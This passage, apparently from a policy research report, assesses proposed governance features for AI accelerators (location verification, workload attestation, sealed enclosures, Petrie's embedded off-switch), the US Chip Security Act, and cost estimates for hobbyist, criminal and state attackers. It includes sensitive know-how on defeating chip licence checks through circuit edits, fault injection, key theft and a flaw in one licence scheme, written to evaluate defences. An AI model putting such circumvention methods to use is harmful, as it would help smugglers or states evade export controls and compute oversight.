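Laboratories also have limited time. ENISA expects the testing of a new chip to take about three person-months and says an evaluator is unlikely to spend more than three months attacking it. Tarnovsky spent six months on one chip family. The US intelligence project described in the Snowden documents had enough staff to spend about four person-years on each product, 16 times the laboratory's effort. A laboratory can extrapolate from a partly successful attack, but it can't score one that nobody had time to find. A certificate in the top class is therefore useful but weaker than it sounds, because it means that competent people found no attack scoring below 31 points in a few months.

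The exploitation score measures the effort of attacking one more chip, regardless of how many the attacker wants. An attack that takes two hours per chip gets 3 points, and so does one that takes seven, although the difference over 1,000 chips is 5,000 hours. O'Donoghue (2026), who chairs the standards body's group of attack experts, says in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* that the method is used in places its designers never intended because there are few accepted alternatives. For devices with unique keys, he argues, the catastrophe would be an attack that scales easily from one device to the rest. He adds that manufacturers regularly patch connected devices and that the method barely considers attacks made up of several parts.

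The sample factor also fits accelerators badly. ENISA says that the cost of samples matters, but the points depend only on how many the attacker uses. Ruining nine accelerators at $30,000 each would cost $270,000 and add no points, while using 101 chips that cost a few cents each would add 3. For a product made in the millions, an attack counts as impractical once it uses up 500 samples in the exploitation phase. That many accelerators would cost $15 million, which would stop most criminals but not necessarily a state.

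Some of the reasoning also assumes that the owner is the victim. In one of ENISA's examples, an attack that takes a week is impractical because the issuer cancels the card within days of its owner reporting it lost. An owner who extracts an accelerator's attestation key has no reason to report anything, so the manufacturer may never learn that it should revoke the key.

Putting the accelerator in a sealed, tamper-responding enclosure would mean scoring attacks on a different points scale. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) assigns an expert 2 points for identification and 3 for exploitation, compared with 5 and 4 for smart cards. A buyer choosing between a protected chip and a protected box therefore can't directly compare their totals.

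## Governance features proposed for AI chips and the attackers they are meant to stop

Whether a chip's protection is good enough depends on what it protects and who wants to break it, and the main proposals for governance features in AI chips differ on both. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring or restricting AI computing by how close they are to being usable. The table lists the four kinds that demand the most from the hardware.

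| Proposal | What the attacker must not copy or change | Main attacker | Ansari's rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Location verification | The private key that signs the chip's replies | Smugglers and dishonest resellers | Near-term in software, needs research for strong tamper resistance |
| Attestation of workloads | The private key and the record of what the chip ran | A developer hiding a training run | Needs research |
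| Sealed enclosures | The enclosure and the secrets inside it | Possibly a government that has signed a treaty | Needs research |
| Usage licences and off-switches | The stored public key, the usage allowance and the circuit that halts the chip | An owner without permission to use the chips | Needs research |

Petrie names the attackers his off-switch is meant to stop. For each of the other proposals, the attacker is inferred from the proposal's purpose.

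### Proving where a chip is and what it ran

The leading method of location verification measures delay. A server at a known place sends the chip a random challenge, the chip signs it with its private key, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply after t seconds means the distance to the chip is at most

d = c t / 2

where c is the speed of light. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres, and several servers together can narrow the area. An owner can delay a reply, which makes the chip look farther away than it is, but can't speed one up. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that several dozen servers would be enough, and that setting up and running the system would cost under $1 million over several years.

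The method locates the chip's key rather than the chip itself, so a smuggler who had copied the key could answer from a computer in an approved data centre while the chip ran elsewhere. But reading a key from a switched-off chip usually destroys the chip, so the smuggler would need a way to read the key that leaves the chip working, a key that many chips share, or a copy from the manufacturer.

Workload attestation would let a developer prove facts about a training run, such as that its total computation stayed below a legal limit, without handing over the model or the data. Accelerators such as the H100 already have some of the necessary hardware, but NVIDIA designed it to protect cloud customers' data. According to a report from the research organisation RAND, which Ansari quotes, these features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

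Another scheme, by Yonadav Shavit, relies on inspectors as well as chips. Firmware logs a fingerprint of the model at intervals during training, and inspectors later check the logs from a sample of chips. A developer hiding a run on thousands of accelerators would have to falsify the logs on nearly all of them, or hope that the inspectors didn't pick a chip with unaltered logs. Ansari reports that the protocols for checking the logs are still at an early stage.

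### Sealing the chip in a box

The best-known enclosure design is FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), by Petrie, Aarne and others. It puts a second processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure to monitor all instructions and data that pass to and from the AI chip. If somebody breaks in, the enclosure wipes its secrets and can blow fuses that disable the chip permanently. In one version, the chip would need a licence approved by a majority of a group of governments, so the enclosure would have to resist attacks by a government that owned the chips and had lost the vote.

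A single barrier is easier to strengthen than protection spread over a whole die, but all the security depends on it. The enclosure of IBM's 4758 survived years of academic attacks, though it didn't have to let out several hundred watts of heat. FlexHEG's designers are confident that some version is feasible, but Ansari quotes their warning that "early versions may need to compromise on security" and that reaching a high standard could take several years. Nobody has published how much the second processor would slow the accelerator down.

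### Petrie's embedded off-switch

The simplest usage licences would adapt features that chips already have. RAND describes a scheme in which an accelerator drops to 1% of normal performance when its licence expires, and compares it to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks processor features. The H100 also has counters that record how many operations it performs. Ansari considers these the weakest basis for a licence, because firmware can access them and NVIDIA built them for debugging.

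Petrie's firmware design from 2024 had the same kind of weakness, since an attacker might need to defeat only one check. In 2025 Petrie proposed spreading thousands of independent security blocks across each accelerator instead. Each block controls a simple but essential piece of logic, such as an adder or a switch that routes data left or right. The licence process has four steps:

1. The block generates a random 128-bit number, which the chip's owner passes to the regulator.
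2. The regulator signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The block checks the signature with the regulator's public key and adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation that the block permits reduces the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops its piece of logic.

The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. The chip stops by default because a regulator couldn't reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is offline in an unknown location.

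The random number prevents an owner from reusing an old licence. If each of the 10,000 blocks on a million chips received two licences a day for five years, the regulator would sign about 36 trillion licences, and the chance that a new number matched an old one would be about 1 in 10²⁵. Unlike the 2024 design, the new one doesn't need a permanent record of used licences, which an attacker could try to alter.

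The circuit that checks signatures makes up most of each block. A compact published version has just under 9,000 gates, or about 36,000 transistors at four per gate, so Petrie allows 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

Each block stores only the regulator's public key, in mask ROM, so the main design has no secret for an attacker to extract. But nobody can change mask ROM in a finished chip, so if someone stole the matching private key, every chip with that public key would permanently accept forged licences. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to sign each licence and giving different batches of chips different keys. Each new key would probably need at least one new mask, so the batches might have to be large.

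Petrie aims to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips. His main attacker is a non-state group with hardware expertise and about $1 billion, working in secret. A more ambitious aim is to stop a state that possesses the chips and attacks them openly, perhaps with secret knowledge of flaws in the cryptography. A budget of $1 billion comes to $100,000 for each of 10,000 chips, more than three times the price of a $30,000 accelerator, so Petrie's main attacker must be somebody who can't simply buy unrestricted chips.

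### How well thousands of blocks might hold up

Thousands of blocks should protect very well against circuit edits. Petrie expects that an attacker would have to disable at least the majority of them. If that took 5,000 edits, each with a 99.9% chance of success, and any failure ruined the chip, only about one chip in 150 would survive. This protection doesn't depend on Petrie's doubtful claim that gallium beams can't edit chips below 7 nanometres.

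The argument that the design would resist fault injection is weaker. Petrie points out that an attacker would have to disturb thousands of separate circuits, but the faults may not all have to succeed at once. A block keeps its allowance until the chip uses it, so an attacker might be able to work through the blocks one at a time. At ten seconds each, 10,000 blocks would take 28 hours, and the attacker would have to start again after every loss of power. A voltage fault also affects everything on the same supply, and identical blocks may fail in the same way. Petrie suggests randomising the timing of the checks and adding glitch detectors that reset a block's allowance. A detector that also reset the surrounding blocks would make a gradual attack much harder.

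Blocks with the same design have the same logical flaws, and a debugging override could disable all of them together, so Petrie recommends mixing several designs on each chip, including one without any cryptography. In that design, each block shares 10,000 secret bits with the regulator, and a valid licence must contain 50 of those bits, selected by a random number. Someone who had recorded 100 licences could know up to half of the secret. Petrie estimates that guessing a licence would then take 2²⁵ tries, or about a year at one per second.

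That estimate is too high if the block picks a new random number for every try, because some numbers select mostly bits that the attacker already knows. Each bit in a guessed licence has an average probability of 3/4 of being right, so the whole licence has a probability of about (3/4)⁵⁰, or one in 1.8 million. Making 1.8 million tries takes about 20 days. Storing 20,000 secret bits instead of 10,000 would raise the time to roughly 500 years. The flaw is easy to fix, and outside review of a real design should catch mistakes of this kind.

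No prototype is publicly available to review. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for a block once designers add glitch detectors and defences against attackers who measure power consumption to learn a key. The main design has no secret key, so only the concern about glitch detectors applies to it. Even at 120,000 transistors per block, 10,000 blocks would have only 1.5% as many transistors as an H100.

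Fitting the blocks into a real accelerator is likely to be a bigger problem than their size. Designers would have to place thousands of them without slowing the chip, and make every useful path through the chip depend on several of them. A factory insider could also tamper with the design. Petrie proposes taking apart and imaging a sample of finished chips to check for this, but few laboratories could do that well on a leading-edge accelerator.

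Owners would also worry about reliability. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so chips keep working when the connection to the regulator fails. But because the allowance resets to zero whenever a chip powers on, a data centre that lost both its power and its connection would stay down until licences arrived by another route, such as a satellite link or a courier. Each chip would also have to send out at least 10 kilobytes of random-looking data per round of licences, which the operator of an isolated data centre might not want to allow.

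### Resisting a state or leaving evidence for inspectors

Petrie's ambitious case requires chips that resist a state. Ansari argues for a lower standard and divides the attackers into three groups:

- Companies trying to avoid licence costs would mostly look for software flaws, which signed firmware and secure boot can largely address.
- Well-funded non-state groups could also inject faults and measure power consumption, but only on selected chips.
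- States could edit circuits and reverse-engineer whole chips, though Ansari thinks that doing this to thousands of chips would be economically implausible. Ansari worries more about a state planting a backdoor during design or manufacture.

Protection against companies and non-state groups only has to make breaking it more expensive than complying. Against states, Ansari wants tamper-evident hardware combined with inspections, modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites to check that countries keep their promises. Ansari draws here on *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by Aarne, Fist and Withers for CNAS, a Washington think tank. Aarne also worked on FlexHEG, and the two goals overlap, since an enclosure that wipes its keys when opened also shows that somebody opened it.

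Inspectors wouldn't have to examine every chip. If an owner has altered a fraction f of the chips and inspectors examine n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The table shows how many chips they would need for a 95% chance, and what that would cost if the examination destroyed chips worth $30,000 each.

| Share of chips altered | Chips to examine | Value of the chips |
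| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 | $0.9 million |
| 1% | 299 | $9 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $90 million |

Inspections are therefore good at finding large-scale cheating, but they would probably miss an owner who altered 100 chips out of 100,000. The figures also depend on inspectors recognising every altered chip. Voltage faults may leave no mark on the die, and an owner with enough warning could remove the modchips before the inspectors arrived.

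The choice between requiring tamper evidence and requiring tamper resistance depends mostly on whether inspectors can enter the data centre. A treaty can give them that right, but American officials have no right to enter a Chinese data centre that runs smuggled accelerators. Tamper evidence is therefore much less useful than tamper resistance for enforcing export controls.

Some of the researchers who developed these ideas warn against relying on them too soon, without rejecting them. According to Ansari, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Sastry, Heim and colleagues, called remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative" and "unproven". The RAND report, which Heim also co-wrote, found that more research was needed before such features could stay secure in an adversary's hands.

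The political objections may be harder to overcome than the technical ones. Few governments would want to depend on chips that a foreign regulator could switch off. Sharing the decision among several countries might help, but Ansari found no detailed design for doing so.

Chips with strong governance features are also years away. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take four more years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If development began at the end of 2026, enough would be in use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

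### What the Chip Security Act would require

The US Congress is considering a much more modest step, the Chip Security Act, which is meant to stop the smuggling of advanced AI chips, mainly to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' bill record, *Chip Security Act*.

Lawmakers then tried to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for over half a century. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the Act and two other bills on chip exports. Faisal (2026) reported the next day, in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, that Scott's was the last approval needed. The Act was not yet law at that point.

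Under the committee's version of the bill, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips within a year of the law taking effect. The mechanism must make it possible to verify, as far as practicable, whether a chip has been illegally diverted. It can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic on-site audits count. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists audits, legal attestations (formal statements, not the cryptographic kind) and location trackers as possibilities. Commerce could therefore carry out the law without requiring any chip to report its location.

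The committee's version requires tampering to be reported but does not require chips to resist it. Commerce would have to write a rule requiring notice whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is outside forbidden places, including when there is evidence of tampering. It would also have to assess stronger mechanisms within two years, after which it "may" require them and would have up to two more years to do so. If the bill became law in December 2026, stronger protection might not be compulsory until December 2030, if ever. The May 2025 version had shorter deadlines and used "shall" where the new one uses "may".

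The 2025 version of the *Chip Security Act*, in the copy from Rep. Huizenga's office, would also require officials to study, among other things, the feasibility, reliability and effectiveness of methods that prevent tampering. The copy on congress.wiki adds an estimate of the cost of tampering with chips, or disabling their protection, at scale. No public estimate of this kind exists for a real accelerator, so the study could be more useful than the reporting rule. The final wording may differ, because the *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (House Rules Committee), which Huizenga proposed for the defence bill in June 2026, begins with an assessment of possible mechanisms and a report to Congress.

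The Congressional Budget Office expects the work to require ten full-time staff and cost $12 million up to 2031. The staff would write the rules, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The listed tasks don't include laboratory examination of suspect chips, although tamper-evident hardware would depend on it.

Industry accounts conflict on whether chips can report their location reliably. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA hasn't confirmed this. On 30 November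 it announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its accelerators must use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits, as Faisal reports. A smuggler would presumably try to bypass the software before paying for laboratory work.

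## Estimating the gap between hobbyist, criminal and state attackers

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* calls a protection tamper-resistant if it makes an attack too expensive for some but not all relevant attackers. Deciding which attackers a protected accelerator would stop therefore requires an estimate of the attack's cost. Nobody seems to have published a well-supported estimate for a real accelerator, but a rough one is possible as long as its guesses are easy to see and change.

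### The formula and its inputs

The total cost C of attacking N chips is

C = F + N (c + qV)

F is the cost of the first success, c is the labour and machine cost per chip, q is the chance of ruining a chip, and V is the chip's value. N is the number of chips the attacker works on, so N(1 − q) of them still work at the end.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, list much the same factors: the success rate, the available equipment, and the time and cost of each modification. They add that N depends on the attacker's goal. Stealing data might require one device, while getting round a licence might require thousands or millions.

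| Input | Value | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First success on an accelerator (F) | $5 million | Assumed |
| Hours per chip | 7 | Tarnovsky's figure for a much smaller and older chip, assumed to hold for an accelerator |
| Price per hour, with an operator | $365 | University of Washington rates in early 2025 |
| Chance of ruining a chip (q) | 20% | Assumed |
| Value of a chip (V) | $30,000 | Assumed |

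The hourly price is the only figure here that is a published price for something an attacker could buy, and it is for a general-purpose instrument. The $5 million figure is 25 times Tarnovsky's estimate for the Infineon chip, and could easily be ten times too high or too low.

### One secret shared by every chip

If all the chips hold the same secret, the attacker has to extract it only once, and N no longer matters. The best evidence on cost comes from the antifuse attack on the RP2350. Zonenberg and colleagues allow up to two weeks for the first-time work and up to two days for each chip after that. Ten working days of a specialist's time at $165 an hour cost $13,200. An assumed 20 hours on a FIB at $200 an hour add $4,000, and preparing and reading the target chip adds about $3,100. The total is roughly $20,000, or about $5,000 for someone who does all the work personally and doesn't count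 the time. Neither total includes equipment for removing the chip's layers.

Attacking an accelerator would cost much more because of F, assumed to be $5 million. Each attempt would cost about $33,000, including the destroyed chip. If only one attempt in four succeeded, the attempts would cost about $130,000 on average, less than 3% of F. If the secret is shared, a designer therefore gains very little by making extraction fail more often.

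F is also the input on which attackers differ most. In a report on protecting AI models from theft, RAND (2024) warns against judging a state's ability by the full cost of an attack. States build capabilities and reuse them, so each additional attack costs them much less. Tarnovsky's experience fits this, since about two-thirds of his six months went into skills he could reuse. A laboratory that already had such skills might pay $1.7 million for its first success instead of $5 million.

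One of the few more recent estimates comes from *The Immutable Tensor Architecture*, a November 2025 design paper that proposes a chip with an AI model's weights built into its circuits. The paper estimates that the equipment needed to recover the weights would cost $500,000 to $2 million, or $5,000 to $10,000 a day to rent. It concludes that the design raises the cost of copying a model from about $1,000 to at least $50,000.

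That $50,000 would pay for only five to ten days of rental. Imaging 15 layers of a 1-square-centimetre die with 10-nanometre pixels takes about 17 days of microscope time, so $50,000 looks low for recovering a whole model. According to the paper, though, measuring the chip's power consumption might be cheaper. These are the designers' own figures for a chip they are proposing, and nobody has tested them.

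### One edit on each of 10,000 chips

Suppose that disabling a licence check takes one circuit edit per accelerator. At seven hours per edit and $365 an hour, this costs $2,555 a chip, or about $26 million for 10,000 chips. Editing all 10,000 takes 70,000 hours. An instrument running a little over 16 hours a day, every day, provides about 6,000 hours a year, so finishing within a year takes 12 instruments.

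An attacker on this scale would probably buy the instruments. Twelve would cost $12.6 million, at $1 million each plus $50,000 each for a year's running costs. If each operator works 1,800 hours a year, the attacker would need 39 operators, who would add $5.9 million at $150,000 each. The total of about $18 million is less than the rent, and the attacker would keep the instruments.

The seven-hour estimate may well be too low. Zonenberg and colleagues only read a memory, so their timings don't support it, and Tarnovsky's chip was much simpler than an accelerator. An attacker also has to take the accelerator off its board, remove its heat sink, and reassemble and test it afterwards.

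At a 20% failure rate, the attacker ruins 2,000 accelerators worth $60 million, which is more than the work costs. Adding the cost of the rented instruments and the first success brings the total to about $91 million for 8,000 working chips, or $11,300 each. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Change | Total cost | Cost per working chip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $91 million | $11,300 |
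| First success costs $50 million | $136 million | $16,900 |
| Machine and operator cost $600 an hour | $107 million | $13,400 |
| Each chip takes 21 hours | $142 million | $17,700 |
| 5% of chips ruined | $46 million | $4,800 |
| 50% of chips ruined | $181 million | $36,100 |
| A locked chip is worth only $10,000 | $51 million | $6,300 |

The $600 is the top of Zonenberg and colleagues' range for renting a machine with a trained operator. FIBs are getting cheaper, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, but halving the hourly price would reduce the $91 million by only about $13 million.

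The failure rate matters much more. If it is above about 45%, each working chip costs more than $30,000, and buying unrestricted accelerators would be cheaper if the attacker could find a seller. No published figure shows whether an outsider's failure rate on a leading-edge chip would be closer to 5% or 95%.

Edited chips may also fail later. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,000 accelerators, which had 466 interruptions in 54 days, or between eight and nine a day. If a tenth of the 8,000 edited chips failed within a year, they would add about two interruptions a day. The owner could probably tolerate the interruptions, but would lose another $24 million worth of chips.

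Ansari gives no cost figures for the claim that editing thousands of chips is economically implausible even for a state. On these assumptions, editing that many looks expensive but plausible, because a state that can't buy unrestricted accelerators might be willing to pay $11,300 to unlock one. Ansari would be right if most edits failed, or if each chip needed many edits.

Small operations cost more per working chip because the cost of the first success is spread over fewer chips. An attacker who edits 100 accelerators pays about $73,000 for each one that works, and this figure falls below $30,000 only after about 320 attempts.

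### A thousand edits on each chip

Petrie's embedded off-switch would force an attacker to make thousands of edits on every accelerator. Even 1,000 edits would be far harder than one, because a single failed edit can ruin the chip. If each edit succeeds 99% of the time, the chance that all 1,000 succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 4 in 100,000. An attacker who started with 10,000 accelerators would have only a 35% chance of getting even one that works.

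| Success rate per edit | Chips that survive 1,000 edits | Chips needed for each working one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 0.004% | 23,000 |
| 99.9% | 37% | 2.7 |
| 99.99% | 90% | 1.1 |

The result is very sensitive to the success rate. A laboratory that cut its failures from one in 100 to one in 1,000 would have about 8,500 times as many working chips. Petrie also suggests building redundancy into each security block, such as several copies of its usage counter, so that one edit isn't enough to defeat it. If defeating each block took two edits, the survival rate in the middle row would fall from 37% to 14%.

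Time is a more dependable obstacle than the failure rate. At an hour per edit, the 1,000 edits each chip needs would take 1,000 hours of instrument time and cost $365,000, even if every edit succeeded. Editing ten thousand chips would occupy almost 1,700 instruments for a year. A practised laboratory could work faster on a repeated pattern of blocks, but it would have to average less than five minutes per edit for the work on each chip to cost less than a new accelerator.

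All this assumes that there is no shortcut, such as a stolen signing key. A well-funded attacker would look for one first.

### A forum estimate of under $1,000 per chip

A much lower figure comes from an online forum discussion about whether someone could modify all the chips in a data centre. jonathan h, a user who has also posted job openings for TamperSec, answered that it would probably cost less than $1,000 per chip. TamperSec develops secure enclosures for AI hardware, so it has a commercial interest in people believing that such attacks are cheap. The estimate may still be right, but it needs checking.

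He put FIB rental at $100 to $350 an hour, a university operator at $165 an hour, and a single modification at under an hour. The instrument and operator would cost at most $265 to $515 per chip. But he allowed about a day of preparation per chip, and eight hours at the operator's rate add $1,320, which brings the total to about $1,600 to $1,800. The cost per chip stays under $1,000 only if preparation costs less than about $60 to $90 an hour, or if the attacker prepares many chips at once, which seems possible.

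A bigger problem is that the forum estimate uses prices and preparation times from the antifuse attack at 40 nanometres. Zonenberg and colleagues stripped the wiring off a chip that never had to run again, whereas an accelerator must still work at full speed after the attack. The estimate includes nothing for ruined chips. A one-in-thirty chance of ruining a $30,000 accelerator would add $1,000 per chip on average. The estimate also leaves out the cost of achieving the first success. If that were $5 million, it would add $500 per chip when spread over 10,000 chips.

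The discussion also wrongly places NVIDIA's H100 on a 3-nanometre process. TSMC makes it on 4N, a version of its 5-nanometre process, so the chip is easier to edit than the discussion implies. Correcting the mistake slightly strengthens the case for a low price, but the discussion still lacks evidence that anyone can make such an edit in an hour.

He said a research project he was mentoring would produce more accurate numbers within two or three months. Those numbers do not seem to have appeared, and neither Petrie's 2025 paper nor Ansari's 2026 paper gives a cost per edited chip. The forum figure is best read as the price of instrument time after an attacker has solved the hard problems.

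### IBM's classes and RAND's levels

The IBM classification of attackers dates from 1991. The 1996 paper *Tamper Resistance* quotes its definitions:

- Class I, clever outsiders, are often very intelligent but may not know enough about the system. They have moderately sophisticated equipment, and usually exploit an existing weakness instead of creating one.
- Class II, knowledgeable insiders, have specialised training and experience, may have access to most of the system, and often have highly sophisticated instruments.
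- Class III, funded organisations, can assemble teams of specialists with complementary skills and have a great deal of money.

Skill, inside knowledge and good instruments no longer go together as they do in the IBM scheme. A hobbyist is usually in class I, but one with access to a university FIB has a class II instrument without any inside knowledge. Class III is also very broad and could include both a pay-TV piracy group and a national intelligence agency.

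RAND's five "operational capacity" levels, from OC1 to OC5, are more useful for an estimate because they include budgets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions. The last column of the table applies the costs estimated above.

| Level | Staff and time | Budget | What the budget could buy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1, amateurs | One person, several days | $1,000 | Less than three hours on a FIB with an operator |
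| OC2, professional opportunists | One person, several weeks | $10,000 | A known memory extraction on about three cheap chips |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months | $1 million | A first success like Tarnovsky's |
| OC4, standard state operations | 100 people, one year | $10 million | A first success on an accelerator, then attempts on about 580 more |
| OC5, top-priority state operations | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion | One edit on each of 10,000 accelerators, with over $900 million left |

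RAND designed the levels for attempts to steal AI models, mostly by hacking, so a group with the budget for a given level may lack the skills to attack a chip. Ten experienced hackers with $1 million would still need to find someone who can edit a live chip. OC3 also includes insiders, who have much less money but may know exactly where the important circuit is.

Editing 10,000 accelerators costs nine times the OC4 budget, mainly because of the ruined chips. RAND estimates that the most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. Such a state could therefore routinely attack a few hundred accelerators, but unlocking 10,000 would probably have to be one of its top priorities.

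### The three attackers compared

The table compares typical attackers. The hobbyist column is based on published projects, while the entries for criminals and states rely more on inference. The budgets are assumptions that roughly follow RAND's levels.

| | Hobbyist | Criminal group | State laboratory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Budget | Up to about $20,000 | About $200,000 to $5 million | $10 million to $1 billion |
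| Instruments | Optical microscope, cheap fault-injection tools, rented hours on better instruments | A rented or second-hand FIB, hired laboratories | Several FIBs and microscopes of its own |
| Staff | One to three, unpaid | About ten, some hired for the job | 100 to 1,000 |
| Time | Months of spare time | Months, as long as it expects a profit | Years |
| Samples | Dozens of cheap chips | Dozens of accelerators at most | Hundreds of accelerators |
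| Design knowledge | Public documents and its own images | The same, plus leaked or bought documents | Possibly stolen or legally seized layout files |
| One shared secret | Yes on some older chips, very unlikely on an accelerator | Yes on some older chips, possibly on an accelerator | Yes on some older chips, probably on an accelerator |
| One edit on each of 10,000 accelerators | No | Very unlikely | Possibly |
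| 1,000 edits on each accelerator | No | No | Not at a reasonable cost |

The gap in design knowledge between criminals and states may be smaller than the table suggests. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated human intelligence threats, such as bribery and former employees who talk, as highly feasible for attackers at every level. They were discussing secrets at AI companies, but employees and contractors also handle a chip designer's layout files. A criminal group that bribed the right person could save a large part of F.

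### Where the gap is small and where it is large

The three attackers differ little in their ability to pay for a single extraction from an older chip. A determined hobbyist with access to a university laboratory could afford the $5,000 to $20,000 estimated for the RP2350. If prices tripled, a hobbyist would struggle to pay but a criminal group wouldn't. A state's main advantages are speed and practice, and practice matters most when only one chip holds the secret.

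It is harder to tell which attackers could extract a shared secret from an accelerator, because nearly all of the cost is F. At $500,000 many criminal groups could pay for it, at $5 million only the richest could, and at $50 million only a state would be likely to try. If somebody published the method, anyone who could repeat it would pay about $33,000, including the cost of the ruined accelerator, and a few wealthy hobbyists could afford that.

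The gap is widest for quiet, repeatable work on thousands of advanced chips. With each change to the inputs, the total cost stays between $46 million and $181 million, far above the OC3 budget and well below the OC5 budget. Even if several inputs were wrong in the same direction, a hobbyist probably still couldn't do this work. It is less clear whether a criminal group could, because it could pay for later edits by selling the first unlocked chips. It would still need the first $5 million, a dozen instruments and several dozen skilled people who all kept quiet.

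Keeping that many people quiet may be harder than paying them. Petrie and Aarne expect a company cheating a domestic regulator to involve only a few trusted employees, because any of them could become a whistleblower. They also expect it to tamper with only a few chips, which it could report as lost if inspectors asked for them. Their example of a larger deception is Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, which involved dozens of employees. The 39 operators needed to edit 10,000 chips in a year would be a conspiracy of about that size, not counting anyone who moves the chips in and out of the data centre. Petrie and Aarne think a state could assign hundreds of specialists to a secret operation, and thousands if it had openly broken a treaty.

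Estimates for states are the least certain part of the comparison. RAND's experts agreed much more about what attackers at OC1 to OC3 could do than about what those at OC4 and OC5 could do. The public evidence on chip laboratories is also weakest for states. A state laboratory that ruined 5% of its accelerators would pay less than half as much per working chip as one that ruined 20%, and outsiders couldn't tell which rate it had achieved.

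A $100 modchip that worked on accelerators would change the comparison more than any of these inputs. With F at $5 million, attacking 10,000 chips would cost $600 per chip, and the attacker would not need a dozen FIBs or 39 operators. A rich criminal group could then carry out an attack that otherwise requires a state's resources. If the modchip's design leaked, hobbyists could build their own copies.
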